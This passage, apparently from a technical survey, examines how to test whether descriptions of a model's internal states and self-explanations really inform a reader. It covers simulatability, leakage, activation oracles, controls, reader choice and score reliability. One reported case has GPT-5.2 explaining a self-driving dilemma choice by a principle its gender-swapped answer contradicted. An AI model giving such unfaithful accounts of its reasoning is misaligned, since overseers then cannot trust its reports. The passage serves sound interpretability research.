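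NSG varied widely between datasets, averaging 43% for diabetes cases but only 6% for dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should hit. For one of the Gemma 3 models, explanations made readers' predictions on the dilemmas clearly worse, with an NSG of −30%.

#### Explanations from outside models

Any plausible explanation of the answer might produce these gains, whoever wrote it. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a different family's model that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations scored 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points higher on NSG in all five families. This held even for Gemma 3 models, which don't write out their reasoning before they answer, so the advantage can't come only from access to written reasoning.

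In one case, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would leave. GPT-5.2 stressed how recently she had joined, while Claude stressed her low pay for her age and education. In the new case, she had been there longer and had more education. GPT-5.2 changed its answer and Claude didn't. All five readers predicted both models' new answers correctly from each model's own explanation, and wrongly when the researchers swapped the explanations.

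However, the outside explanations alone produced NSGs of 28% to 33%, about nine tenths of what the models' own explanations achieved. An outside model can work out what usually matters in a heart disease case, and that is most of what a reader needs. At the baselines in the main test, a model's own explanation adds only about half a percentage point to just over one point of accuracy beyond that. This seems to be evidence of self-knowledge, but self-knowledge does not account for the whole 11% to 37%.

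Some of the gain also came from correcting the readers' tendency to predict changes that didn't happen. When the model kept its original answer, readers without the explanation predicted a change in 17% to 39% of cases, depending on the reader. With the explanation, this fell to between 12% and 20%. An explanation might have some of this effect just by making the original answer sound well founded, whether or not it gives the model's real reasons. It would therefore help to compare the readers with a rule that always predicts no change.

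#### Cases that misled every reader

In between 5.8% of cases (Gemini 3 Flash) and 15.1% (the smallest Qwen 3 model), all five readers predicted wrongly after reading the explanation. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 chose to let the car continue straight and kill four men rather than swerve and kill four women. It explained that the car should avoid taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the genders, it chose to swerve.

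Mayne and colleagues call such explanations highly misleading. But the count includes any case in which all five readers were wrong with the explanation, and some of those readers might have been wrong without it too. Counting only the predictions that the explanations changed from right to wrong would show how much harm they did.

### Why the two studies differ

Explanations produced much more of the possible improvement in one study than in the other, and the readers' baselines don't account for the difference. The baselines averaged between 64% and 75% for the models that Mayne and colleagues studied and about 65% for the classifiers, which left plenty of room for improvement in both studies.

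The kind of task may explain some of this. A dentist's biography usually contains enough to identify the occupation, so a reader can label it without thinking about the classifier. A patient's record often doesn't settle whether the patient has heart disease. On the six datasets with known answers, each with two options to choose from, the models' average accuracies were only between 39% and 67%. To predict a model's answer, a reader has to know how that model weighs age against chest pain, which an explanation can provide.

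The explanations in Mayne and colleagues' study were also closer to the test cases. Readers saw the model's reasons for a nearly identical case, in prose that discussed the main factors. NSG fell when the researchers allowed the new case to differ in up to five details. The classifier study's readers had to apply word lists, or explanations of other texts, to a completely new text.

Reader size is a less likely cause. Mayne and colleagues used larger readers, but the strongest gained only about 5 points, while the weaker ones gained 11 or 12. They also instructed readers to follow the model's reasoning instead of their own beliefs. A similar instruction didn't help in the classifier study, but it may help only when the explanation contains reasoning to follow.

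People may gain less than model readers do. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, ran a similar test with language models' explanations of their answers to general-knowledge questions. With the explanations, the accuracy of 28 participants rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%, an NSG of about 0.05. With about 700 predictions in each condition, that difference could easily be chance. Their average confidence rose from 3.2 to 4.4 on a five-point scale. The weaker model reader improved by about 30 percentage points and the stronger by about 15. But the model readers could decline to answer, and on one set of yes-or-no questions the weaker one scored only 0.405 without explanations, below the 0.5 expected from guessing. Some of its improvement may therefore have come from answering more often.

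None of these experiments tested descriptions of an agent's latents. "This unit fires when the agent holds the key" is a general statement, like the word lists, and a reader has to work out what it implies for the next move. "The agent is heading for the usual corner" applies directly to the next few steps, so it should produce a larger gain. To find out how much of that gain comes from access to the internal state, the experimenter could also score a description based only on the agent's observations and actions. If that description raised the reader's accuracy from 82% to 87%, access to the internal state would account for only one of the six points gained with the original description.

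## Checking whether the description leaks the answer or only restates the input

A description can raise a reader's accuracy without reporting anything about the agent's internal state. It may give away the outcome, as "the agent is about to turn left" does when the reader has to predict the next action. Or it may repeat what the reader could already see, such as a door at the end of the corridor. Either can raise the simulatability gain, so the experimenter has to check for each separately.

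### Adjusting the score for leaked answers

To deal with leakage, Hase and colleagues have the reader make three predictions for every case: one from the input alone, one from the input and the description, and one from the description alone. If the reader gets the outcome right from the description alone, the description counts as leaking. The experimenter computes the gain separately for the leaking and non-leaking cases and then averages the two gains. The result is the leakage-adjusted simulatability (LAS):

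$$\text{LAS}_k = \frac{1}{n_k}\sum_{i:\,k_i = k}(a_i - b_i), \qquad \text{LAS} = \frac{\text{LAS}_0 + \text{LAS}_1}{2}$$

Here $a_i$ is 1 if the reader is right on case $i$ with both the input and the description, $b_i$ is 1 if the reader is right with the input alone, and the leakage label $k_i$ is 1 if the reader is right with the description alone. Each is 0 otherwise. There are $n_1$ leaking cases and $n_0$ non-leaking cases.

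Suppose each of the 1,000 steps in the maze has its own description, and the descriptions raise the reader's accuracy from 82% to 88%. On the 800 steps where the description leaks the action, the number of right answers rises from 690 to 770, a gain of 10 points. On the other 200 steps, it falls from 130 to 110, a loss of 10 points. The descriptions helped only where they leaked the action, and the LAS is 0 because it gives the two changes equal weight.

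Adjusting for leakage can reverse a ranking. On a set of commonsense questions, Hase and colleagues' reader was right 92.3% of the time with one model's explanations and 90.1% with explanations written by people, but the model's explanations had an LAS of −1.3 points, compared with 14.7 for the human ones. Asking people to rate the explanations would not have corrected for leakage, because the best predictor of crowdworkers' ratings was whether the explanation alone gave away the answer.

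The leakage label is fairly crude. Three of the researchers took the reader's place on 600 cases and found 428 leaking explanations, 87 of which the model reader had missed. The label can also mark a description as leaking when the reader only made a lucky guess. In the maze, a reader who sees only the description "the walls are grey" and always answers "forward" is right 70% of the time, so 70% of these uninformative descriptions would count as leaking.

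A bigger problem is that LAS weights the two groups equally, however small one of them is. Suppose 999 of the 1,000 maze descriptions leak, and the reader's accuracy on those steps rises from 82% to 100%. The LAS is then (18 + 100) / 2 = 59 points if the description of the one remaining step corrects the reader's answer, and (18 − 100) / 2 = −41 points if it makes a right answer wrong. Pruthi and colleagues point out that LAS is undefined when every explanation leaks and can be misleadingly high when all but one do.

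Using a model as the reader, Hase and colleagues estimated that human explanations leaked the answer about 85% of the time on commonsense questions and 97% of the time on a task about whether one sentence follows from another. For one model's explanations on the second task, the leakage-adjusted simulatability (LAS) score was 2.7 points, give or take 8.6.

Sia, Belyy and colleagues (2022) found in *Logical Satisfiability of Counterfactuals for Faithful Explanations in NLI* that LAS could even be higher for explanations that were bad by design. Their task was to judge whether a sentence fits a picture. Explanations had a LAS of 0.047 when the generator saw the answer, the sentence and the picture, but 0.068 when it saw only the answer.

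### Teaching with explanations and testing without them

Pruthi and colleagues avoid leakage by withholding the explanations at test time. A student model learns to imitate a teacher model from examples with explanations, and is then tested on predicting the teacher's answers to new examples. A second student learns from the same training examples without explanations, and the difference in accuracy between the two students measures how much the explanations helped.

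In their main experiment, the teacher classified film reviews as positive or negative. Each explanation marked 10% of the words in a review, and the student learned to attend to the marked words. One set of markings encoded the teacher's answer by marking the first tenth of the review if the teacher classified it as positive and the second tenth if negative. This code would get a perfect score in a test where the student sees the markings.

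| Words marked for the student | Accuracy after 1,000 reviews | Accuracy after 2,000 reviews |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.5% | 92.6% |
| Random words | 90.6% | 92.4% |
| Code for the answer | 82.8% | 88.3% |
| Words the teacher gave most attention | 93.9% | 95.2% |

The code made the student worse, probably because the student learned to concentrate on the start of each review. But comparing the results against those with no explanation isn't always enough. A smaller student that learned from 4,000 reviews in a different way improved from 71.1% to 77.4% with the code and to 75.8% with random words, so most of the improvement had nothing to do with what the markings meant.

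Pruthi and colleagues tried the same test on 30 people. Each saw 40 reviews with explanations and then predicted the teacher's answers to 20 new ones. The group with random markings did best, at 75%, compared with 68% and 69% for two real explanation methods, but the differences were not statistically significant. People may need many more examples than this to learn how a model behaves.

The reader could study some episodes with descriptions and then predict the agent's actions in new episodes without descriptions. If the descriptions often mention that the agent is heading for the corner where doors usually are, the reader can learn that habit and use it later. A description of one particular state, such as "The agent is about to turn left", helps the reader predict very little in other episodes, so it can score low on this test even if it is true.

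### When the leaked answer may be a real plan

"The agent is about to turn left" is hard to score because it leaks the next action but may also accurately describe what the state represents. Rejecting every such description would penalize a describer for finding a plan. Hase and colleagues also say that leakage doesn't make an explanation bad.

It helps to know what the describer saw, because a describer that saw the action could have copied it. If it saw only the agent's internal state from just before the action, it may have read the action, such as "left", from that state. This is weak evidence of a plan. The agent computes its action from that state, so the state must contain information about the action even if the agent never looks more than one step ahead.

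A plan should also affect later steps. Suppose the description at the junction is "the agent is about to turn left to fetch the key, and will then go back to the door." The experimenter can tell the reader that the agent turns left, both with and without the description, and ask only about the following 20 steps. The leaked action is then worth nothing, because both predictions start from it. Any further gain has to come from the rest of the description. (It could still be common sense about keys and doors.)

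*Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) used later events in a similar way for language models that reason in writing. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's internal activity. To make training questions, the researchers had a separate model split a chain of reasoning in two and write questions about the second part. Each question had to be hard to answer from the text of the first part, but plausibly answerable from the reasoning model's internal activity during that part. For an agent, the equivalent would be to describe its state in the corridor, well before the junction, and ask which way it will turn.

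The experimenter can also change the situation. If the agent is turning left to fetch the key, it should turn right when the key is in the right-hand room. A description that only leaks the original action, such as "about to turn left", doesn't help a reader predict what the agent will do in that maze.

Sia and colleagues built their alternative to LAS on this idea. Given the sentence "The dog is barking at the girl" and the explanation "The dog is an animal", a program writes the new sentence "The animal is barking at the girl." If the model accepted the first sentence for that reason, it should accept the second. No reader guesses the original answer from the explanation, so leaking that answer can't raise the score. Explanations written from all the information scored 0.126 and those written from the answer alone scored −0.245, so the test ranked them correctly. However, the method requires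 turning an explanation into a simple logical relation, which would be difficult for many descriptions of an agent's state.

### When the description only repeats the input

A description that doesn't leak the answer may still contain only information from the agent's observation. In one version of this problem, which researchers who study activation oracles call "text inversion", the describer works out from the internal activity what text the model was reading, then answers from that text. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* attributes many apparent successes of these systems to text inversion. Such a describer does read the internal state, but the experimenter could have got the same information from the input.

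Li and colleagues tested how far this could explain earlier results. They used two language models with about 8 billion parameters, Llama 3.1 and Ministral, and had each describe the states of a copy of itself. One method, Patchscopes, inserts the activity at a single token into the describer without training it. The other, latent interpretation tuning (LIT), inserts the activity at every token and trains the describer to answer questions about it. The questions were simple ones from earlier studies, such as which currency a country uses.

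For the input-only baseline, the same model got the original text and the question, but no internal activity. The table shows the share of correct answers.

| | Currency | Food's country | Athlete's position | Athlete's sport | Product's company | Star's constellation | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, LIT | 0.79 | 0.45 | 0.66 | 0.84 | 0.67 | 0.41 | 0.64 |
| Llama, Patchscopes | 0.31 | 0.21 | 0.41 | 0.73 | 0.32 | 0.28 | 0.38 |
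| Llama, text only | 0.82 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.43 | 0.64 |
| Ministral, LIT | 0.77 | 0.48 | 0.59 | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.39 | 0.61 |
| Ministral, Patchscopes | 0.14 | 0.01 | 0.22 | 0.61 | 0.47 | 0.15 | 0.27 |
| Ministral, text only | 0.85 | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.83 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.68 |

On average, the text alone did as well as the better method for Llama and beat both methods for Ministral. LIT was significantly better than the text alone on both athlete questions for Llama. This advantage might reflect information in the state, but LIT was also trained to answer briefly, and an answer counted only if it appeared within the first 20 tokens.

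#### Recovering the input from the state

The baseline shows that answering the questions doesn't require the internal state. Li and colleagues next asked whether a describer could recover the text from the state. They trained a separate model on 8.8 million passages to reconstruct a text from Llama's activity in one layer. They then gave the reconstructed text and the question to an ordinary copy of Llama.

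With activity from every token, this two-step procedure scored 0.82, 0.59, 0.58, 0.76, 0.68 and 0.42 on the six kinds of question, averaging 0.64, the same as LIT and the original text. With activity from a single token, the reconstructions were worse, and the best version averaged about 0.31, compared with 0.38 for Patchscopes. However, Patchscopes got credit if any of its many outputs contained the answer. These results show that LIT could have scored as well by reconstructing the text, though they don't prove that it does so.

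This problem may affect agents just as much. DreamerV3 learns its latent states partly by reconstructing the images it receives, so a describer could probably recover much of the scene from those states.

#### When the two models know different things

In the third test, the answers were not in the text. Li and colleagues invented people, each with a country and favourite things, and wrote biographies of them. They trained the model being described on these biographies, which the describer had not seen. In the first version of the data, each person's details fitted the stereotype for their name. In the second, they shuffled the details between people.

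| | Country | Food | Drink | Music | Sport | Board game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stereotyped, text only | 0.36 | 0.13 | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| Stereotyped, Patchscopes | 0.17 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| Stereotyped, LIT | 0.72 | 0.19 | 0.01 | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0.42 |
| Shuffled, text only | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| Shuffled, Patchscopes | 0.09 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.27 |
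| Shuffled, LIT | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.01 |

LIT's score on countries fell from 0.72 to 0.03 after a shuffle made the names useless as clues. The describer's answers then matched the original stereotyped details better than the details the other model had learned. Patchscopes kept some accuracy on sports and board games, but Li and colleagues think this is luck, since there are few popular sports and Patchscopes gets many tries. In a third version, with invented names and details, every method scored zero on everything.

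Training the describer on the invented facts raised LIT's average to 0.24 and Patchscopes' to 0.35. But LIT averaged 0.27 and Patchscopes 0.37 in the reverse test mentioned in the first section, in which only the describer knew the facts, so the describers were apparently answering from their own knowledge in both tests.

Li and colleagues' results mean that a correct description is weak evidence about a model's internal states when the describer could have produced it from the input or its own knowledge. Li and colleagues tested fairly small models, mostly on question answering, and they don't conclude that such descriptions are useless.

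### Keeping the input the same

A stronger test gives two models the same input and checks whether the descriptions of their states differ in the right way. Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026) did this in *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, using language models trained to hint at a secret word without saying it. They trained three copies of each of four base models, one for "moon", one for "ship" and one for "snow". The descriptions came from natural language autoencoders (explained in a later section) that had been trained only on the base models.

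The prompts contained none of the three words and were identical for all copies of a base model. The descriptions of each copy named that copy's word at 12% to 25% of positions and another copy's word at no more than 2.8%. Neither recovering the text nor the describer's own knowledge can explain this difference, because the text and the describer were the same for all three sets of descriptions.

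*When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) extends the control to the model's reply. The user asks for a hint about the secret word, but the researchers force a fixed, neutral reply, so the output contains no clue. *Activation Oracles* (2025) also uses questions whose answers aren't in the input, and reports that its describers can recover facts a model learned in training. This conflicts with applying Li and colleagues' results to all describers. The describers and their training differed, so some describers may read more from a state than others.

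The result also depends on how much of the state the describer gets. Bauer and colleagues asked an activation oracle why a model was about to backtrack in its reasoning. The answers averaged 1.26 out of 5 when the oracle got the activity at only the last token, and 2.10 when it got the last 50 tokens. The second score beat a text-only baseline in which the model itself answered the question given the full text. An experimenter who had tried only the last token might have concluded that the state added nothing.

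An equivalent test for agents gives the key-first and explore-first maze agents from the earlier corridor example the same history of observations. A describer that sees only these observations has no basis for telling the agents apart. If the descriptions of their states reliably identify which agent will turn towards the key, the information must have come from the states.

### Control descriptions

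Often the experimenter has only one trained agent. Control descriptions can then show how much of the gain a text without the right state would produce. The same reader predicts the same cases with each text. In the invented maze, the results might look like this:

| What the reader gets besides the observation | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 82% |
| Description of another state | 82% |
| Caption of the scene by a writer who never saw the state | 87% |
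| Description of the actual state | 88% |

The description of another state has the same style and length as the real one, and it includes any remarks the describer makes about every state, such as "the agent often heads for the top-right corner". If it had scored 86%, most of the gain would have come from these general remarks. Here it adds nothing, so the gain depends on the description matching the state.

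It is better to swap descriptions between steps that look similar, because this makes the control stricter. A description from a random state may be obviously wrong, such as "the agent holds the key" when the reader can see the key on the floor. The reader may then ignore it or, worse, trust it and fall below 82%, which would make the real description look better by comparison.

Mismatched descriptions can also be used to find words that a describer uses too readily. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) counted how often descriptions of one fine-tuned model mentioned another model's target word. This was rare except for generic words such as "book" and "song". For one base model, "book" appeared in 40% of the descriptions of models with a different target word. Finding "book" in a description of the right model is therefore much weaker evidence than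 finding a less common word.

The caption shows what a competent writer can get from the scene alone. It can help even a reader who sees the same scene, because the writer may point out that the door is open or infer where the agent will probably go. Explanations by outside models had a similar effect in the previous section's experiments on language models. The caption writer should be the same model as the describer, with the same instructions, length limit and observations. Otherwise, a difference in scores might come from the writing.

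In the example at the end of the previous section, the description scores only one point more than the caption, so the internal state can account for at most that point. The describer may well have read the key and the door from the state, but the reader could have learned about them from the caption. One point is a net gain of only 10 steps out of 1,000, so it could be chance. The experimenter should check which steps changed. If, on most of them, the agent walked to the usual corner and ignored a visible door, the description probably contains something about the agent that a reader couldn't guess from common sense.

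A caption of the current frame should help a reader least when the agent has to remember something the frame doesn't show, such as whether it has the key. A caption writer who saw the earlier frames could still include that fact, so the control caption needs to draw on the agent's full history before we can conclude that the state holds more than a memory of past observations.

### Descriptions of untrained networks

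Another control is to describe a network that has learned nothing. If its descriptions score as well as those of the trained network, the score can't be evidence of what the trained network learned.

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues ran this control on language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared each trained model with the same model before training and with versions whose parameters they had replaced with random numbers. They trained sparse autoencoders on every version, had a language model describe 100 features from each autoencoder, and scored the descriptions mainly by fuzzing.

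In many settings, the random networks scored about as well as the trained ones. Scores fell to near chance when the researchers fed a trained model fresh random noise in place of each word, so the test could detect a complete lack of structure. The gap between trained and random networks was larger for the smallest models.

The descriptions of the random networks were often true. One feature of an untrained network fired on the word "papers", and its description mentioned that word. A random network scrambles its input, but it scrambles the same word in much the same way each time, so a feature can still pick that word out. The reader's successful predictions depended on a property of the text that survived the scrambling.

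Heap and colleagues measured how many distinct words activated each feature. In trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, as one would expect of more abstract concepts, while those in random networks still mostly responded to one word or a few. An average score hides this difference because simple features are easy to describe.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model trained and randomized parts of the autoencoder instead. Autoencoders with parts fixed at or near their random starting values scored 0.87 on a similar test of descriptions, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. This control addresses a different question, which is whether the features are the model's own or just one of many ways to divide up its activity. The problem isn't limited to sparse autoencoders either. *The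 Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that several other methods, including probes, can also produce plausible explanations of random networks. (The title refers to a brain-scanning study in which standard analyses found signs of social emotion in a dead fish.)

These results may not carry over to agents. Heap and colleagues mention an earlier study of models trained on chess games, in which sparse autoencoders found much more meaningful structure in trained networks than in random ones. They suggest that in language, single words already match concepts, whereas a useful idea in a board game, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, doesn't correspond to any one part of the input. The description "holds the key and sees the door" probably falls between these two cases.

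To run the control on the maze agent, the experimenter would feed the recorded observations and actions through an untrained copy of its network, describe the resulting states with the same method, and have the reader predict the trained agent's actions from those descriptions. If the method trains a describer on the agent's states, the experimenter also has to train a second describer on the untrained copy's states, because the first may fail on a network it wasn't trained on.

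## Choosing the reader and checking that the score repeats

A simulation score depends on the reader as well as the description. *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) used two readers to score the same descriptions of 100 neurons from the language model Llama 3.1 8B. The average score was 0.61 with a small model trained for the task and 0.38 with a larger model that was only prompted. A score can also change when the experimenter repeats the test with the same reader and new examples.

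### People, prompted models and trained readers

People are the natural choice of reader when people will use the description, but predicting a unit's activity is tedious. Choi and colleagues tested each description on 25 passages of up to 65 tokens, so a human reader would have had to predict up to 1,625 numbers per description. Researchers often ask people for something simpler, such as a rating of how well a description fits. Lee and colleagues had five members of their own team give these ratings because they thought the task needed too much care and expertise for crowdworkers. *Beyond Top Activations* used crowdworkers, but time and money limited the comparison to a few layers of image classifiers.

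A prompted model costs less and can switch between tasks without training. Its predictions may be close to those of people. In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, readers inferred a language model's answers from its explanations. GPT-4 agreed with people about as well as people agreed with one another, while GPT-3 agreed less. But agreement doesn't mean that either reader is right, because a person and a model that both expect sensible behaviour will miss the same odd moves. Agreement also varies between tasks. In Hong and Roth's experiment, explanations helped people much less than they helped the model readers.

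Choi and colleagues had to choose among 25 candidate descriptions each for the positive and negative activity of all 458,752 neurons, and they found prompted readers too slow for this. They instead trained a copy of Llama 3.1 8B to take a description and a passage and output a number from 0 to 10 at every token. This reader needs no worked examples in its prompt. Scoring cost $5,174, or about 0.02 cents per description.

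The main risk with a trained reader is that it can learn to predict a unit's activity correctly from a false description. A human or prompted reader tries to work out what the description implies. Choi and colleagues trained their reader to predict the neuron's actual activity, and in the first stage they paired each neuron's activity with randomly chosen candidate descriptions, good or bad. Suppose describers often write "holds the key" for units that fire only when the agent also sees the door. A reader trained on many such pairs could learn to predict activity only when the door is also in view, and the false description would get a high score.

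A second stage of training on only the best-scoring descriptions should reduce this problem. But Choi and colleagues warn that the reader may learn patterns people couldn't follow, and they suggest training future readers on the activity people would predict.

With the trained reader, the machine-written descriptions also scored higher than a human expert's, 0.61 to 0.55. This comparison wasn't neutral, because the reader had been trained on text by a similar describer and used to select the winning candidates. The expert, however, could also revise descriptions to raise their scores. The prompted reader provides fairer evidence, and with it the machine's lead was smaller, 0.38 to 0.34.

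The choice of scoring method can reverse a ranking. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) used a similar trained reader to score descriptions of sparse-autoencoder features. They compared two simple ways of describing a feature. One copied the description of the most similar known feature. The other inserted the feature into an untrained model, asked what it meant, and kept the best of five tries. Copying scored higher (0.59 against 0.40) when a language model judged how closely the descriptions matched reference labels, but slightly lower (0.34 against 0.36) when the trained reader was used.

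Scores from different readers therefore shouldn't go in the same ranking. Transluce, the research organisation where Choi and colleagues worked, has released a trained reader, so other researchers can reproduce scores with the same model. This is harder with a commercial model, because its owner may change or withdraw it.

### When a true description scores low

A true description can score badly if the reader can't apply it. Choi and colleagues' reader at first couldn't score descriptions that mentioned special markers, such as the one that opens a text. The reader used the same vocabulary as the model under study, so it apparently processed the marker's name as the marker itself. The researchers had to add substitute tokens.

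Readers often have trouble with geometry. If Xu and colleagues had kept GPT-4o as their reader for image patches, even a perfect description of a neuron that responds to lamps could have scored near zero, because GPT-4o couldn't locate the lamps precisely enough.

A reader may also know the state and still fail to work out what happens next. *Can Language Models Serve as Text-Based World Simulators?* (2024) gave GPT-4 the full state of a text game and an action, and asked for the complete next state. On a sample from five games, people were right 80% of the time and GPT-4 49%. The researchers had picked the cases so that GPT-4 would get about half of them right where possible, so the size of the gap is weak evidence about ordinary cases. Still, people solved many cases that GPT-4 couldn't. In a game about taking photographs, people got 83% right and GPT-4 got none. Newer models would probably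 do much better, but even a strong reader can make this kind of mistake.

#### Testing the reader on a known rule

To find out whether the reader is at fault, the experimenter can invent a unit. For example, a program can mark the unit as "on" at every step in the maze recording where the door is at most five moves away by the shortest route. The reader gets that rule as the description and predicts when the unit is on. The description is correct because the rule defines the unit, so any errors come from the reader, the wording or missing information in the log.

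Suppose this unit is on for 100 of the 1,000 steps, and the reader counts squares as if the walls weren't there. It answers "on" for 250 steps, including all 100 when the unit is on. The correlation is only 0.58, although the description is perfect. A program that applies the rule to the same log would score 1, so the log contains all the information the reader needs. If a distance-based description of a real unit scores 0.55 with this reader, that score is poor evidence that the description is wrong.

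The invented rules should resemble the descriptions the experimenter wants to score, because a reader may do well on "the agent holds the key" and fail on "the agent picked up the key exactly three steps ago". Bills and colleagues wrote 19 "neuron puzzles", made-up activity patterns with known rules. Lee and colleagues used these puzzles to test describers. The puzzles could also test readers if the experimenter supplies the rule and hides the pattern.

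A low score is hard to interpret without a known rule. The reference labels in Li, Guo and colleagues' study scored only 0.43 with the trained reader, and descriptions from models trained to imitate those labels scored slightly higher, at about 0.45. The researchers blame errors in the labels, which is plausible, but a weak reader could also have lowered both scores.

Training can sometimes give a reader a skill it lacks. Li, Guo and colleagues also had the model Qwen 3 8B predict how its output would change after they altered part of its internal activity. Its predictions were exactly right in 5% of cases before training and 64% afterwards. That model received the internal activity instead of a description, so it wasn't a reader in the usual sense. But an experimenter could train a reader on thousands of invented units with known rules about distance and timing. Every description in the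 training data would be true, so the training wouldn't teach the reader to correct bad ones.

### Repeating the test with new examples

Even with a fixed reader, scores for the same unit can vary a great deal. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues measured this on sparse-autoencoder features from two language models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B. Gemini Flash was always the reader. They changed one part of the procedure at a time:

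- the corpus, or collection of text, with four options: two kinds of general web text, Wikipedia and computer code
- the random draw of examples, repeated five times, with 10 passages from the feature's 100 most strongly activating ones each time
- the describer, which was either Gemini Flash or GPT-4o-mini
- the wording, with three paraphrases of each description

They scored each version by simulation, detection, fuzzing and purity. For purity, the reader rates how clearly each passage expresses the described concept, and the score is high if the feature is most active on the highly rated passages.

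#### The intraclass correlation

To summarize how well the scores repeat, the researchers used the intraclass correlation (ICC). It is the share of the total variance that comes from lasting differences between features:

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

Here $\sigma^2_{\text{between}}$ is the variance between features and $\sigma^2_{\text{within}}$ is the variance between repeated scores of the same feature. An ICC near 1 means that repeated scores of a feature vary little compared with the differences between features. An ICC near 0 means that one score of a feature is almost no help in predicting the next.

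The table shows invented scores for three units, each tested with two random draws.

| | Stable, draw 1 | Stable, draw 2 | Unstable, draw 1 | Unstable, draw 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit A | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Unit B | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Unit C | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Average | 0.47 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.47 |

Both halves contain the same six scores, and the averages barely change between draws, but the ICC is 0.95 for the stable scores and −0.11 for the unstable ones. The ICC estimates a share of variance, which can't be negative, but the estimate can fall below zero when a unit's repeated scores differ from each other more than the differences between units would suggest.

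#### Results on the two language models

These are the ICCs, with Pythia first and Apertus second in each cell:

| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.03, 0.16 | 0.15, 0.41 | 0.08, 0.02 | 0.12, 0.11 |
| Random draw | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.35, 0.16 | −0.01, −0.08 |
| Describer | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.30, 0.13 | 0.48, 0.29 |
| Paraphrase | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 | 0.65, 0.85 |

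Simulation scores hardly changed when only the wording changed, but they didn't repeat across random draws. The ten highest-scoring features in one draw overlapped with the ten highest in another about as much as would be expected by chance, so using the scores from a single draw to pick features to study would have been more or less the same as picking them at random.

The description was also regenerated for each draw, but this wasn't the main reason the scores varied. For one Pythia feature, three of the five draws produced the same description, "Algebraic equations, variable assignments, and mathematical expressions", yet the scores were 0.25, 0.73 and −0.01. The researchers attribute the variation to the test passages. Randomness in the reader is unlikely to explain it, since that would also have lowered the ICC across paraphrases, which were all scored on the same passages.

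The scores repeated poorly even between the two collections of general web text. Poor agreement between scores on web text and computer code is easier to explain, because a feature may really behave differently on code.

The study also compared three sparse autoencoder designs. According to the main text, the random draw accounts for 59% of the variance in simulation scores on Pythia, and the design accounts for less than 7%. The appendix gives 50% and 2%. Either way, if each design is scored with only one draw, a small difference between two designs could easily come from the draw.

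#### How far to trust these figures

The instability may partly come from the way this study ran its draws. The average simulation scores for the five draws were 0.21, 0.27, 0.52, 0.08 and −0.12 on Pythia, and 0.15, 0.21, 0.46, 0.09 and −0.13 on Apertus. If chance in the choice of passages had affected each feature separately, the effects would mostly have cancelled out over the 159 or more features in each average, and the two models wouldn't have scored high and low on the same draws. Something that all features in a draw shared, such as the order of the test passages, probably shifted the scores. A uniform shift wouldn't change the ranking, though, so it can't explain why the top ten kept changing.

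The ICC also depends on how much scores differ between features. Average fuzzing scores were mostly between 0.51 and 0.57, barely above the 0.5 expected from guessing, so there was little signal for a second test to reproduce. Detection scores varied little between features, so small changes in the scores could reduce the ICC.

Van der Ben and colleagues stress that they measured consistency, not truth. With the invented maze unit, a reader who applies "holds the key" literally would get the same score on the full recording every time, but the description would still be false. The study also doesn't show what happens when the reader changes. Gemini Flash both wrote and read the paraphrases, which may have made the wording seem to matter less than it does. When GPT-4o-mini wrote them, the ICC for simulation was 0.80.

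The researchers recommend repeating the test with several random draws and treating an ICC below 0.5 as a warning. For an agent, the closest equivalent is to give the describer different episodes each time and score each description on new episodes.

### Putting an interval on the gain

A simulatability gain needs a range as well as a single number. In the maze, the description raises the reader's accuracy from 82% to 88% on 1,000 steps. Suppose it corrects 90 wrong predictions and spoils 30 right ones. The other 880 predictions are right both times or wrong both times, so they don't affect the gain. With $b$ corrected predictions, $c$ spoiled ones and $n$ steps, the gain and its standard error are:

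$$\text{gain} = \frac{b-c}{n}, \qquad \text{SE} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

The gain is 60/1,000, or 6 points, and the standard error is about 1.08 points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, so it runs from about 3.9 to 8.1 points. If the experimenter ignored the pairing and treated the two accuracies as coming from separate sets of steps, the interval would be wider, from 2.9 to 9.1 points.

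The comparison with the scene caption, whose writer never saw the agent's state, is much less certain. Suppose the description corrects 45 of the predictions the reader makes with the caption and makes 35 others wrong. The gain is 1 point, with an interval from about −0.8 to 2.8, so the state may have contributed nearly 3 points or nothing. At the same rates, the interval would exclude zero after just over 3,000 steps.

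#### Why whole episodes should be resampled

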